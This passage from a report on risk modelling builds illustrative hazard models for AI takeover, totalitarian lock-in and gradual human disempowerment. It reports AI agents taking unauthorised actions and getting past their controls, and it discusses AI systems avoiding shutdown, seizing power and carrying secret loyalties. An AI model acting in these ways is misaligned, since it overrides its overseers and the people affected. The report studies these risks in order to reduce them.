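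Failed attempts can change the total risk in either direction. Suppose that, once capable systems exist, there is a 10% chance of a takeover attempt each year and each attempt has a 5% chance of success (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Effect of the first failed attempt | Chance of takeover within 20 years |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Better controls cut later chances of success to 1% | 5.5% |
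| Damage and disorder raise later chances of success to 10% | 14.3% |

The panel's forecasters also disagreed about this, with some expecting warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

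### Unauthorised actions as near misses

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) did things nobody had authorised. A modeller might be tempted to treat these cases as precursors, as Hellman treated the Cuban missile crisis, and multiply their frequency by the chance that one leads to takeover.

But we can't estimate that chance from a record with no takeovers in it. Suppose there were twenty such incidents in a year (an invented number) and none led to a takeover. The 1/(n + 2) rule from the nuclear models would give the next incident a 1 in 22 chance of leading to one, and the next twenty together about a 49% chance. These figures come from the rule's starting assumption and would be the same for twenty incidents of any kind.

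The incidents also differ from a takeover attempt, because an agent that breaks its limits to finish an assigned task isn't necessarily trying to gain lasting control. The systems change every few months, so last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's systems. The number of reported incidents also depends on how many agents are running, how closely developers watch them and how much developers choose to publish. A rise could mean worse behaviour or just better monitoring.

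The incidents are still evidence that agents sometimes get past the controls meant to contain them. In a model that breaks takeover into steps, the incidents could help estimate how often the first step happens. The modeller would need to divide the number of incidents by the hours that agents worked, and keep incidents in tests separate from those in ordinary use. Estimates for the later steps, in which a system avoids shutdown and gains enough power to keep control, would have to come from other sources.

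## Totalitarian lock-in

A totalitarian regime tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives. A model of this hazard needs an entry rate, the yearly chance that such a regime takes power, and an exit rate, the yearly chance that it loses power. If the exit rate is zero, the outcome is absorbing, or permanent.

### From one country to permanent rule

Lock-in is easier to model as a chain of stages. At the *national* stage, a major state has become totalitarian. At the *global* stage, it rules the world, or no other state can challenge it. At the *locked* stage, it has closed every way its rule could end. Each year the world can advance along the chain or fall back.

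Suppose that a normal world has a 1% chance each year of reaching the national stage. A national regime has a 2.5% chance of ending and a 0.1% chance of becoming global. A global regime has a 1% chance of collapsing, which returns the world to normal, and a 0.2% chance of locking itself in. All five rates are invented, although the 2.5% is close to a historical figure discussed below. The last column of the table lowers the global regime's chance of collapsing to 0.1% a year:

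| Stage | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1,000 years, with the lower exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.8% | 67.7% | 58.6% |
| National | 26.8% | 26.1% | 22.7% |
| Global, but could still end | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| Locked | 0.12% | 4.0% | 11.2% |

The lower exit rate almost triples the share of worlds locked in after a thousand years, although totalitarian regimes are no more likely to arise. A global regime has a 67% chance of locking itself in before it collapses, up from 17%. Over a century, the change raises the locked-in share only from 0.12% to 0.15%, because few worlds reach the global stage in that time.

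### Forecasts of the first step

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects little change overall. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three do.

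The entry rate depends on the chance that at least one of the eight countries becomes authoritarian. This is at least 25%, the forecast chance that two or more do. If the countries' outcomes were independent, each would need about a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian to match that forecast, and the chance of at least one would be 64%. Over the fourteen and a half years to the end of 2040, 25% and 64% work out to about 2% and 7% a year. The best estimate is probably between the two, because the same technology would affect all eight countries, so their outcomes would not be independent.

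Even 2% is probably too high for the chain above, because many authoritarian governments are far from totalitarian. The forecasts also don't cover whether such a government could extend its rule to the rest of the world or how long it would last.

### How long dictatorships last

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records when and how autocracies ended between 1946 and 2010, covering 280 regimes in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the rules that determine which group governs, so a regime can outlast its leader. Iran's monarchy survived a change of shah and ended only with the revolution of 1979, when clerics took over. Iran since 1925 therefore counts as two regimes but one unbroken *spell* of autocracy.

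The table converts the median durations into yearly exit rates, assuming that the rate is constant:

| What has to end | Median duration | Yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| A military regime or one-man dictatorship | 8 years | 8.3% |
| Any autocratic regime | 14 years | 4.8% |
| An unbroken spell of autocracy | 28 years | 2.4% |

The last two rows are consistent with each other. Slightly more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so a regime exit rate of 4.8% implies a rate of just under 2.4% for a return to democracy.

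A lock-in model should use the rate at which spells of autocracy end, because people haven't escaped tyranny if one group of tyrants replaces another. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that force prevents democracy, since the regimes that people have to remove by force may differ in other ways.

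If an autocracy has a 2.4% chance of ending each year, it has about an 8% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. But this extends 65 years of data far into the future. Most of the regimes in the data were not totalitarian, and they all had other countries around them.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

A constant exit rate implies that a regime in its two-hundredth year is as likely to fall as one in its twentieth. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this over longer periods in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), using survival analysis on hundreds of premodern states. They found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) contrasts this with people, whose risk of death doubles every six or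 seven years after infancy. Because the states' risk stopped rising, a few lasted much longer than the rest.

Ageing can make a large difference to the odds of lock-in. Suppose a regime's exit rate starts at 0.2% a year, rises steadily to 1% in year 200 and then stays there (all invented numbers). The regime has a 67% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.01% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the rate stayed at 0.2%, those chances would be 82% and 13.5%.

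Other studies have found different patterns. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes an earlier study of 42 ancient empires in which the risk of ending did not change with age. *Cliophysics* finds that in many modern African countries, a political system's risk of ending starts high, falls, and rises again much later.

Deciding when a state has ended is also a problem. Kemp, who worked on the study of premodern states, counts both complete collapses and changes of dynasty after a coup as endings in his dataset. Many of those endings would leave a tyranny in place, so a rate based on them would be too high for a lock-in model. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) adds that Scheffer's team left out states after 1800 partly because modern states work so differently. The study is a reason to test an exit rate that rises with age, but it can't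 provide the rate for a future world government.

### The exits a world regime might lack

Dictatorships have ended in several ways. When a leader dies, the successor may want to rule differently. Officers and officials can defect, by staging a coup or refusing to put down a revolt. A foreign army can invade, as happened to Nazi Germany in 1945. Competition from freer and richer countries can also weaken a regime, because its people see that life is better elsewhere.

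A world regime would have no foreign enemies or competitors, but it would be permanent only if it also removed everything else that could end it. Suppose that succession, defection, war and competition each end a regime at a rate of 0.6% a year (an invented figure), for a total of 2.4%. Removing any three of these causes would make the regime last about four times as long on average, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only 0.24%.

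The ways a totalitarian regime can end may not be independent. In a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that how long such a regime lasts depends mainly on succession. A regime could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then risk falling behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without that risk. This would make succession less dangerous for the regime, which would also face no threat of war from other states.

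In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand. He also quoted this figure on Econlib (2008), and acknowledged that it involved guesswork. If the yearly chance of such a long-lasting regime emerging is constant, it is about 1 in 19,500.

Caplan's 5% could mean a 50% chance of a world regime that has a 10% chance of lasting, or a 5% chance of one that is certain to last. It isn't compatible with a fixed exit rate of 1% a year, because even ten regimes in a row with that rate would have only a 0.04% chance of including one that lasts a thousand years. Anyone who accepts Caplan's figure must therefore think that a world regime could be far more stable than past dictatorships.

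Efforts to prevent other catastrophes could raise the entry rate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan worries that dangers such as climate change or engineered diseases might encourage countries to form unions that favour surveillance. A disaster that has already happened could have a similar effect.

### How AI could close the remaining exits

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that it could preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer, and run institutions that competently pursue those goals for all that time.

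*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how lock-in might work. The rulers write a constitution, train an AGI to have enforcing it as its goal, and give the AGI the power to do so. They store copies of its weights in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it. Newer AGIs may change as they learn, but the rulers can reload the original to check that their goals are still the same.

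Such a system would avoid the problem of succession, because an AGI doesn't grow old. It would also make defection less likely, because AI systems trained to be loyal could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise turn against the regime. Stored copies would protect the system from accidents. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are five copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a year, and the regime replaces lost copies at the end of each year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is then 1 in 10 billion.

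AI could also make it easier to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that people planning a coup have always needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. AI that could replace those people would remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They describe three dangers: AI systems could be loyal to a single leader, developers could build secret loyalties into them, or a small group could have access to much more capable systems than anyone else.

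In the model, this raises the chance that a country becomes totalitarian and lowers the chance that it recovers. Coups, uprisings and other uses of force ended more than 80% of the one-man dictatorships that fell in Geddes and colleagues' data. If a dictator no longer depended on people who could turn against him, the historical exit rate would be much too high to use in the model.

The chance of reaching the locked stage should therefore depend on when suitable AI arrives. The Forethought essay gives odds of over one in three that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI progress, begins within ten years. It also predicts that many of the new ways to make institutions last will follow in quick succession. A program can use the same arrival date as in its model of AI takeover, and set the chance of lock-in to zero before that date. If the enforcing AI stops obeying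 its rulers and keeps power for its own ends, the program should count the result only as an AI takeover.

### Why a world regime might still end

Goals might drift despite these precautions. The AGI would have to interpret the constitution in situations that its authors never imagined. Reloading the original AGI shows whether newer systems agree with it, but not whether the original understood its goals as the rulers intended. The rulers might also change their minds while they still had the power to rewrite the constitution.

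One reader of the Forethought essay objected that actors who lock in their goals will lose to those who can still change. This is a good reason to doubt that one country could preserve its system forever while competing with others. It applies much less to a regime that already rules the world and can stop rivals from emerging.

Rivals could still come from inside the regime. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates historical farming states that can conquer each other or collapse when there are too few positions for their growing elites. About 30% of the simulated states collapse this way, and their neighbours annex the rest. Few rivals are able to invade the largest empires, but all of these empires collapse from within.

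We would expect this pattern if a world government closed the external exits and left the internal ones open. But the simulation assumes that elites come to outnumber the available positions, which needn't happen in a regime run mostly by AI.

Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, model factions that choose between accepting the existing order and starting a costly rebellion. In their model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can cause a sudden collapse once political inequality has built up. The state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data, so they tested how the results changed with different inputs. The model therefore shows that a regime can look secure just before it falls, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

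Technical failure is a stronger objection to the claim that AI could make a regime last for millions of years. The 1 in 10 billion figure assumes that the copies fail independently. If they share a flaw that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling all of them in a given year (another invented number), the regime still has a 99% chance of surviving a thousand years, but almost no chance of surviving a million.

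Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so every estimate of the exit rate is an extrapolation. Rates based on past dictatorships include ways of ending that a world regime might not have, while rates close to zero rely on technology that nobody has tested for this purpose. 80,000 Hours thinks permanent totalitarianism is much less likely than a long-lasting kind, partly because a regime would have to solve serious technical problems while its citizens and other countries resisted it. This seems right, but it isn't enough to rule out permanence.

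The program should set once per run whether a regime can close all its exits. If this is possible in only 10% of runs (an invented figure), the share of runs locked in after a thousand years in the earlier example falls from 4% to 0.4%.

### Grading the severity

The severity of totalitarian rule depends on how far it reaches and how long it lasts:

| Outcome | How to treat it in the model |
|---|---|
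| Repression in one country that eventually ends | A non-fatal catastrophe |
| A century of global tyranny | A severe catastrophe that may still end |
| Permanent global rule | An absorbing state |

A modeller can compare the harm done by totalitarian regimes by counting the person-years lived under them. Twenty-eight years of rule over 100 million people amount to 2.8 billion person-years. A century of rule over 8 billion people amounts to 800 billion, nearly 300 times as many. If a global regime falls, the world should usually enter the damaged state instead of returning straight to normal as it does in the simple chain above, because the survivors would have to rebuild institutions that nobody alive remembered.

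The model should count global regimes that could still end separately from those that are locked in. In the example with a 1% exit rate, about 1.4% of worlds are under global totalitarian rule after a century, but only 0.12% are locked in. Treating all 1.4% as permanently lost would overstate the fatal outcomes about twelvefold.

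## Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment begins with companies, governments and individuals handing work and decisions to AI systems, rather than with a seizure of power as in a takeover or a dictatorship. They do so because each handover makes something cheaper or better. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence this way even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever tries to gain power.

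### Why institutions serve people now

According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get their money from work. If AI systems did the work, less of the money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce for them.

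States also depend on their citizens. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to the public than those that rely on taxes from their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be similarly unresponsive. Automating the army and the police would remove the chance that they refuse orders, as with AI-enabled coups. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them have usually died out with those people. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

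The state might not protect people from changes in the economy. If a government replaced lost wages with payments, people would come to depend on it just as it stopped needing them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their profits to lobby against restrictions. Any company or country that kept people in charge would risk falling behind competitors that handed control to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today, but they no longer direct the economy or the state. In *absolute disempowerment*, which could end in extinction, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

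### Does there have to be an event?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which an abrupt event such as an AI takeover causes catastrophe, from *accumulative* risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and surveillance and fake news are widespread. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and the blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and wars.

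A yearly hazard works for this scenario if the model also tracks how fragile the world has become. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shock of this size has a 5% chance of happening each year. If it happens in the first year, it has a 0.2% chance of causing permanent collapse, and that chance rises by 0.2 percentage points every year. The fatal hazard then rises from 0.01% in year 1 to 1% in year 100. The total chance of collapse is 2% over the first 20 years and 40% over the century.

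In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, disempowerment can happen without a shock at the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. If the program makes one draw a year for such a process, it gives the same risk to a world that has barely started to delegate decisions as to one that has delegated nearly all of them.

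It is also unclear which year the program should record for the catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch of a 40% chance that, between 2030 and 2040, humanity cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 5% a year over the decade. But Critch expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050, so a model that counts deaths would date the catastrophe up to twenty years after people lost control. A survival model should instead record the year recovery became impossible, even if nobody noticed at the time.

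### A level with a point of no return

One way to model the drift is to give each world a level of human influence and update it every year. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give some support for a graded level in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can have more or less of it. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts the things they rely on.

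Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes an equation for such a level. C is the capacity of human institutions to challenge and change the recommendations of AGI systems:

C next year = C × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions about resources that AGI systems make without human deliberation. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8% and α, the yearly loss of skill from lack of practice, at 9%. α applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. If AGI systems make all the decisions and the capacity goes unused, it falls by 17% a year, to 6% of its original level after 15 years.

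Sahoo also proposes a *reversibility threshold*, below which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions wouldn't attempt it. With the central values of δ and α, capacity falls to the threshold in 15 to 20 years. Other values give 8 to 50 years. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay the crossing from about year 18 to year 25, and protected budgets for long-term planning delay it to about year 38. Sahoo doesn't give a number for the threshold in the text, and says it would depend on how fast AI improves and how much institutions have delegated.

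The paper presents the threshold as a robust finding because capacity reaches it under all three sets of values tested. However, the equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can never rise. Any steady decline will eventually cross any threshold above zero. The results therefore don't show whether people could rebuild what they had lost.

To test this, a modeller can add a recovery term. Let L be the level of human influence, starting at 1, and let

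L next year = L − dL + g(1 − L)

Here d is the yearly loss and g is the share of the lost influence that people regain each year. If d is 8% and g is 4% (an invented figure), L falls and levels off at g/(d + g), or one-third.

| Threshold (invented) | Crossed without recovery | Crossed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | After 11 years | After 19 years |
| 0.3 | After 15 years | Never |

With recovery, a small difference in the threshold determines whether humanity permanently loses its influence within two decades or keeps a third of it. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so the program should draw it at random once per run. It should also add random good and bad years, which could push L below 0.3 in some runs even though the average path never falls that low. Once L is below the threshold, the program sets g to zero.

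### A chain of stages

A modeller who finds a precise level of influence too artificial can use a few broad stages instead:

1. AI systems advise and people decide.
2. AI systems decide, but people often overrule them.
3. People rarely overrule AI systems and are losing the skills to do so.
4. People have no real influence but could still regain it.

Once a world leaves stage 4, humanity there has permanently lost its influence. If every stage has a 5% yearly chance of leading to the next and worlds never go back (both invented assumptions), then on average each stage lasts 20 years and the whole process takes 80.

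To finish within 20 years, a world has to advance at least four times in 20 yearly draws. The chance of no advance is 35.8%, of one 37.7%, of two 18.9% and of three 6.0%. These add up to 98.4%, which leaves a 1.6% chance of finishing. The table compares the chain with a single hazard of 1.25% a year, which also takes 80 years on average:

| | Four stages | Single hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss within 20 years | 1.6% | 22% |
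| Within 50 years | 24% | 47% |
| Within 100 years | 74% | 72% |
| Hazard in year 21 | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Hazard in year 101 | 2.7% | 1.25% |

The single hazard and the chain give nearly the same total over the century to 2126, but the choice between them matters a great deal for policy. A reform that stopped all further loss of influence from year 20 would come too late for 22% of worlds under the single hazard but for only 1.6% under the chain.

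An uneventful start is also less reassuring under the chain than under the single hazard. After 20 years, nearly all worlds in the chain still have a way back, but 64% have moved at least one stage towards losing it. A world in stage 4 has an average of 20 years left, whereas under the single hazard the average is always 80 years, however much people have delegated.

### What reversal changes

Worlds can also move back, for example when a government bans automated decisions in its courts. The next table keeps the 5% chance of advance and adds a yearly chance of going back one stage from stages 2, 3 and 4:

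| Yearly chance of going back | Average time to permanent loss | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 years | 1.6% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 122.5 years | 1.3% | 50% |
| 5% | 200 years | 1.0% | 32% |
| 10% | 520 years | 0.7% | 14% |

Reversal makes little difference in the first 20 years, because the few worlds that reach the final stage that early mostly do so without a setback. Over a century, a 10% chance of reversal cuts the risk by about four-fifths, so the chance of reversal deserves as much attention as the chance of advance.

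Assuming the same chance of reversal at every stage may be too optimistic. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose the means to resist as they lose influence, so reversal should become harder at each stage. If the yearly chance of reversal in stage 4 is 10%, two-thirds of the worlds that reach that stage go back before people permanently lose their influence, compared with only one-sixth if the chance is 1%.

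### What could people measure each year?

To estimate the chances of advance and reversal, a modeller needs yearly data on how much influence people have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do. Sahoo adds the number of times people challenge AI recommendations. Most of these measures are only proposals, so a modeller cannot download data for them.

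Labour's share of income is the easiest measure to obtain, but Kulveit and colleagues report only that it has been remarkably stable. It may also respond late to automation. They show a simplified projection in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

Slow changes are hard to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labour's share starts at 60% and falls by half a percentage point a year, with random variation around that trend that has a standard deviation of two points. An analyst would typically need about ten years of data before the downward trend was twice its standard error, a common test for telling a trend from chance. By then the share would have fallen to about 55%. Random variation in real economies often lasts for several years, which would make detection slower. *AI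 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same problem for armed forces, where commanders might not notice a decline in human control until they had given up their authority. It suggests using long-term studies and time-series methods to look for the decline.

Sahoo uses American federal spending on prevention and long-term planning as a measure of government capacity. This spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, which Sahoo takes as evidence that repeated crises wear down the ability to plan. The data cover one country and depend on which programmes count as prevention, and they don't isolate any effect of AI. Sahoo also gives these sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars.

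The number of human decision-makers could also be a misleading measure of human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use large language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants shape what these teams produce, human influence could fall while the number of human workers stayed the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could keep their formal authority after losing any real effect on decisions.

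An average can also hide differences in influence between people. Chin and colleagues note that one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. If a few owners of AI companies gained influence while everyone else lost it, the average might not change. A modeller should therefore record how widely influence is spread as well as how much people have.

### Would people let it happen?

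Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat society as too passive. Their scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. People have organised against technologies that threatened them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the American screenwriters' union fought for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow, because many workers whose jobs are now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

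Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protection and stricter AI laws than the United States, while the Chinese government keeps tighter control over its companies. Assuming each of three such blocs has the chain's 74% chance of permanent loss within a century, the chance that all three lose their influence is 41% if their outcomes are independent and 74% if competition forces them all along the same path.

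Kulveit and colleagues anticipate parts of this criticism. They agree that people can still intervene, and propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and faster democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade costly rules, and countries that gave up the economic benefits could lose power to those that didn't. They also argue that AI could help governments predict and stop unrest.

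The historical examples show that people resist, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The protesters also lived in economies that still needed human workers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. Jedlička's criticism is a strong reason to include reversal in the model, but it doesn't show how likely reversal would be in the later stages. Resistance could also turn into violent conflict, which would be a separate danger.

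Kasirzadeh replies to a different objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that today's world is much more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors would never recover, so an accumulative model still needs a separate estimate of the chance of recovery.

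Another objection is that people would keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge (2025), who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their great initial wealth. The landowners lost influence to other people, so their case is only weak evidence about losing influence to AI systems. It does suggest that owning property isn't enough to stay in charge when the economy changes quickly.

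### Could politics reverse the end state?

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", which is a claim about what people would be able to do in practice. If AI systems still obeyed instructions, a government could in principle order them to hand decisions back. But it would need enough people who understood the systems to replace them, and a way to survive competition with countries that kept using AI. Citizens would also need a way to make the government act when it no longer depended on their work or taxes.

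Relative disempowerment seems easier to reverse than absolute disempowerment, because people would still be alive, possibly rich, and perhaps still able to vote. A modeller could give it a low exit rate instead of treating it as an absorbing state. Absolute disempowerment leaves people with fewer resources to recover. If a small group comes to direct the AI systems and keeps power, the program should count the outcome as totalitarian rule.

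In the chain with a 5% chance of reversal, people have permanently lost their influence in 32% of worlds after a century. If they could also reverse that final loss at 5% a year, only 15% of worlds would be in the final state. If the exit rate were 0.1%, nearly all of the 32% would still be in that state. Telling an exit rate of 0.1% from zero would take a century of data, which would not exist until long after the decisions that mattered, so the modeller has to choose between the two rates by judging how much political power people would have left.

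## Combining the hazards in one simulated year

A combined model runs all the hazards on the same simulated world. A war can then interrupt AI development, and a world already lost to a permanent dictatorship can't be lost again to a pandemic.

### The yearly steps

Each run follows one world:

1. Before the first year, draw every quantity that is uncertain but stays the same throughout the run. Examples are the basic yearly rates, how much soot a nuclear war would lift into the stratosphere, and whether a world dictatorship could close all its exits.
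2. At the start of each year, update the level of technology and the level of international crisis.
3. Work out this year's hazards from the technology, the crisis level and the state of the world, then draw whether each catastrophe happens.
4. Draw the severity of each catastrophe that happens.
5. If the outcome is absorbing, record its type and the year, and end the run. Otherwise, move the world to the damaged state and subtract any lost progress from its technology.
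6. If the world was already damaged and nothing new has happened, draw whether it recovers.
7. Record the year's events and the state of the world.
8. Go back to step 2, unless the run has reached the last year.

The program then returns to step 1 and draws a new world.

It isn't always obvious whether a quantity belongs in step 1 or step 2. Ord distinguishes two kinds of good news about climate change. People have cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Researchers have also found evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which suggests the risk was always lower than they thought. A program should therefore update emissions every year but draw the climate's sensitivity once per run. It should also draw the difficulty of controlling advanced AI once per run and update the amount of safety research every year.

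The simulation should track the level of technology separately from the calendar year, as the perils-focused model from *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* does with its years of progress. The post suggests that the 2008 financial crisis might have set progress back by a couple of years. The yearly probability of hazards such as engineered pandemics and AI takeover should depend on the level of technology, while the probability of an asteroid impact can stay the same every year.

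The simulation needs a separate count of weapons, because a war that sets technology back thirty years doesn't remove unfired warheads. The survivors could still have a modern arsenal despite their outdated economy.

### Two events in the same year

If two independent hazards each have a 0.2% chance of striking in a given year, both will strike in the same year only once every 250,000 years on average. The program's rule for handling such coincidences hardly matters at these probabilities, but it can matter a lot in a year when the hazards are much more likely.

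Suppose that at the height of an AI transition the world faces a 30% chance of takeover and a 20% chance of extinction from some other cause (both invented). If the draws are independent, both come up in 6% of worlds. The chance of losing the world is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% whatever the program does with that 6%, but the shares differ:

| Rule for worlds in which both come up | Takeover | Extinction |
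|---|---|---|
| Count takeover | 30% | 14% |
| Count extinction | 24% | 20% |
| Draw a date for each and count the earlier one | 27% | 17% |

A modeller who always checks the hazards in the same order will overstate the first one on the list. Drawing a random date within the year for each event avoids this. When only one of the events is fatal, the program ignores the non-fatal event if it falls after the fatal one, but if it falls before, the record should show that the world was already damaged when it was lost.

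When neither event is fatal, the world suffers both. The program shouldn't add the death tolls, because that would double-count people whom either event alone would have killed. If two catastrophes would each kill 30% of people, and a person's chance of dying in one doesn't depend on the other, 49% survive both (0.7 × 0.7) and 51% die.

An event early in the year can also change the hazards for the rest of that year. The easiest rule is to apply the new hazards from the following January, which ignores up to a year of extra danger. This is harmless if the danger lasts for decades, but if most of it falls in the first few months, the program needs monthly steps.

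### Counting each event once

The entries in a list of hazards often overlap. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of experts to find which of 302 hazards catalogued by the United Nations and the International Science Council could escalate into a global catastrophe. It identified ten, including nuclear agents and nuclear winter; radiation; international armed conflict; and environmental damage from conflict. One nuclear war could involve all four. The list works well for helping governments prepare, but a simulation that drew each of the ten separately would count the same war several times.

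The modeller needs a written rule that assigns each event to one hazard. For catastrophes that involve AI, a reasonable rule is to classify the event by who acted and what they were trying to do. Under this rule, a person using a chatbot to help make a virus counts as an engineered pandemic, while an AI system releasing a virus to seize power counts as a takeover attempt.

The rule has to apply to the forecasts as well as the program. Suppose the forecast chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 0.2% a year, and a quarter of that risk comes from pandemics that people start with the help of AI (invented figures). If the pandemic hazard already includes those pandemics, the AI hazard should be 0.15% a year.

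Triggered events cause a similar problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wars happen in 1% of years and each has a 10% chance of setting off a pandemic. Wars then add 0.1% a year to the pandemic hazard. If the historical rate of pandemics is 0.5% a year and already includes those set off by wars, the program should use 0.4% for pandemics with other causes.

A simulation can also count a catastrophe's aftermath twice. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats survivors of a collapse firing the old world's remaining missiles as part of the original catastrophe. A yearly program could instead draw the later attack as a second war. Either choice works, as long as the severity of the first war doesn't already include deaths from the second.

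### Hazards with a shared cause

If the simulation draws each hazard independently, a bad year for one does not change the probability of a bad year for another. This is reasonable for asteroids and pandemics, but many of the man-made hazards share causes.

Besides their ten hazards, Stauffer and colleagues identify climate change and AI as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. Such a process belongs in step 2 of the program as a level that several hazards depend on, in addition to any hazard it poses directly. The program can then use a single arrival date for capable AI to raise the chance of takeover, make dictatorship easier to sustain and increase the number of people able to make a virus.

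AI progress could raise some hazards and lower others. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives the example of AI surveillance, which could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, and it could weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing previously hidden weapons. A modeller who represents AI progress as one multiplier on all hazards would miss the possible reduction in pandemic risk.

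Great-power conflict is another shared cause. It makes nuclear war more likely and can push governments to develop dangerous weapons quickly. It also makes it harder to agree on rules for AI or share information about an outbreak. The earlier nuclear example used an invented hazard of 0.1% in calm years and 2% in crisis years, with about 14% of years spent in crisis. If we assume, again for illustration, that the hazard of an engineered pandemic follows the same pattern, each event happens in 0.36% of years on average. If the simulation draws the two events independently at that average, both happen in the same year about once in 76,000 years. If both hazards rise in the same crisis years, this happens about once in 18,000 years, more than four times as often, although each event is as common as before.

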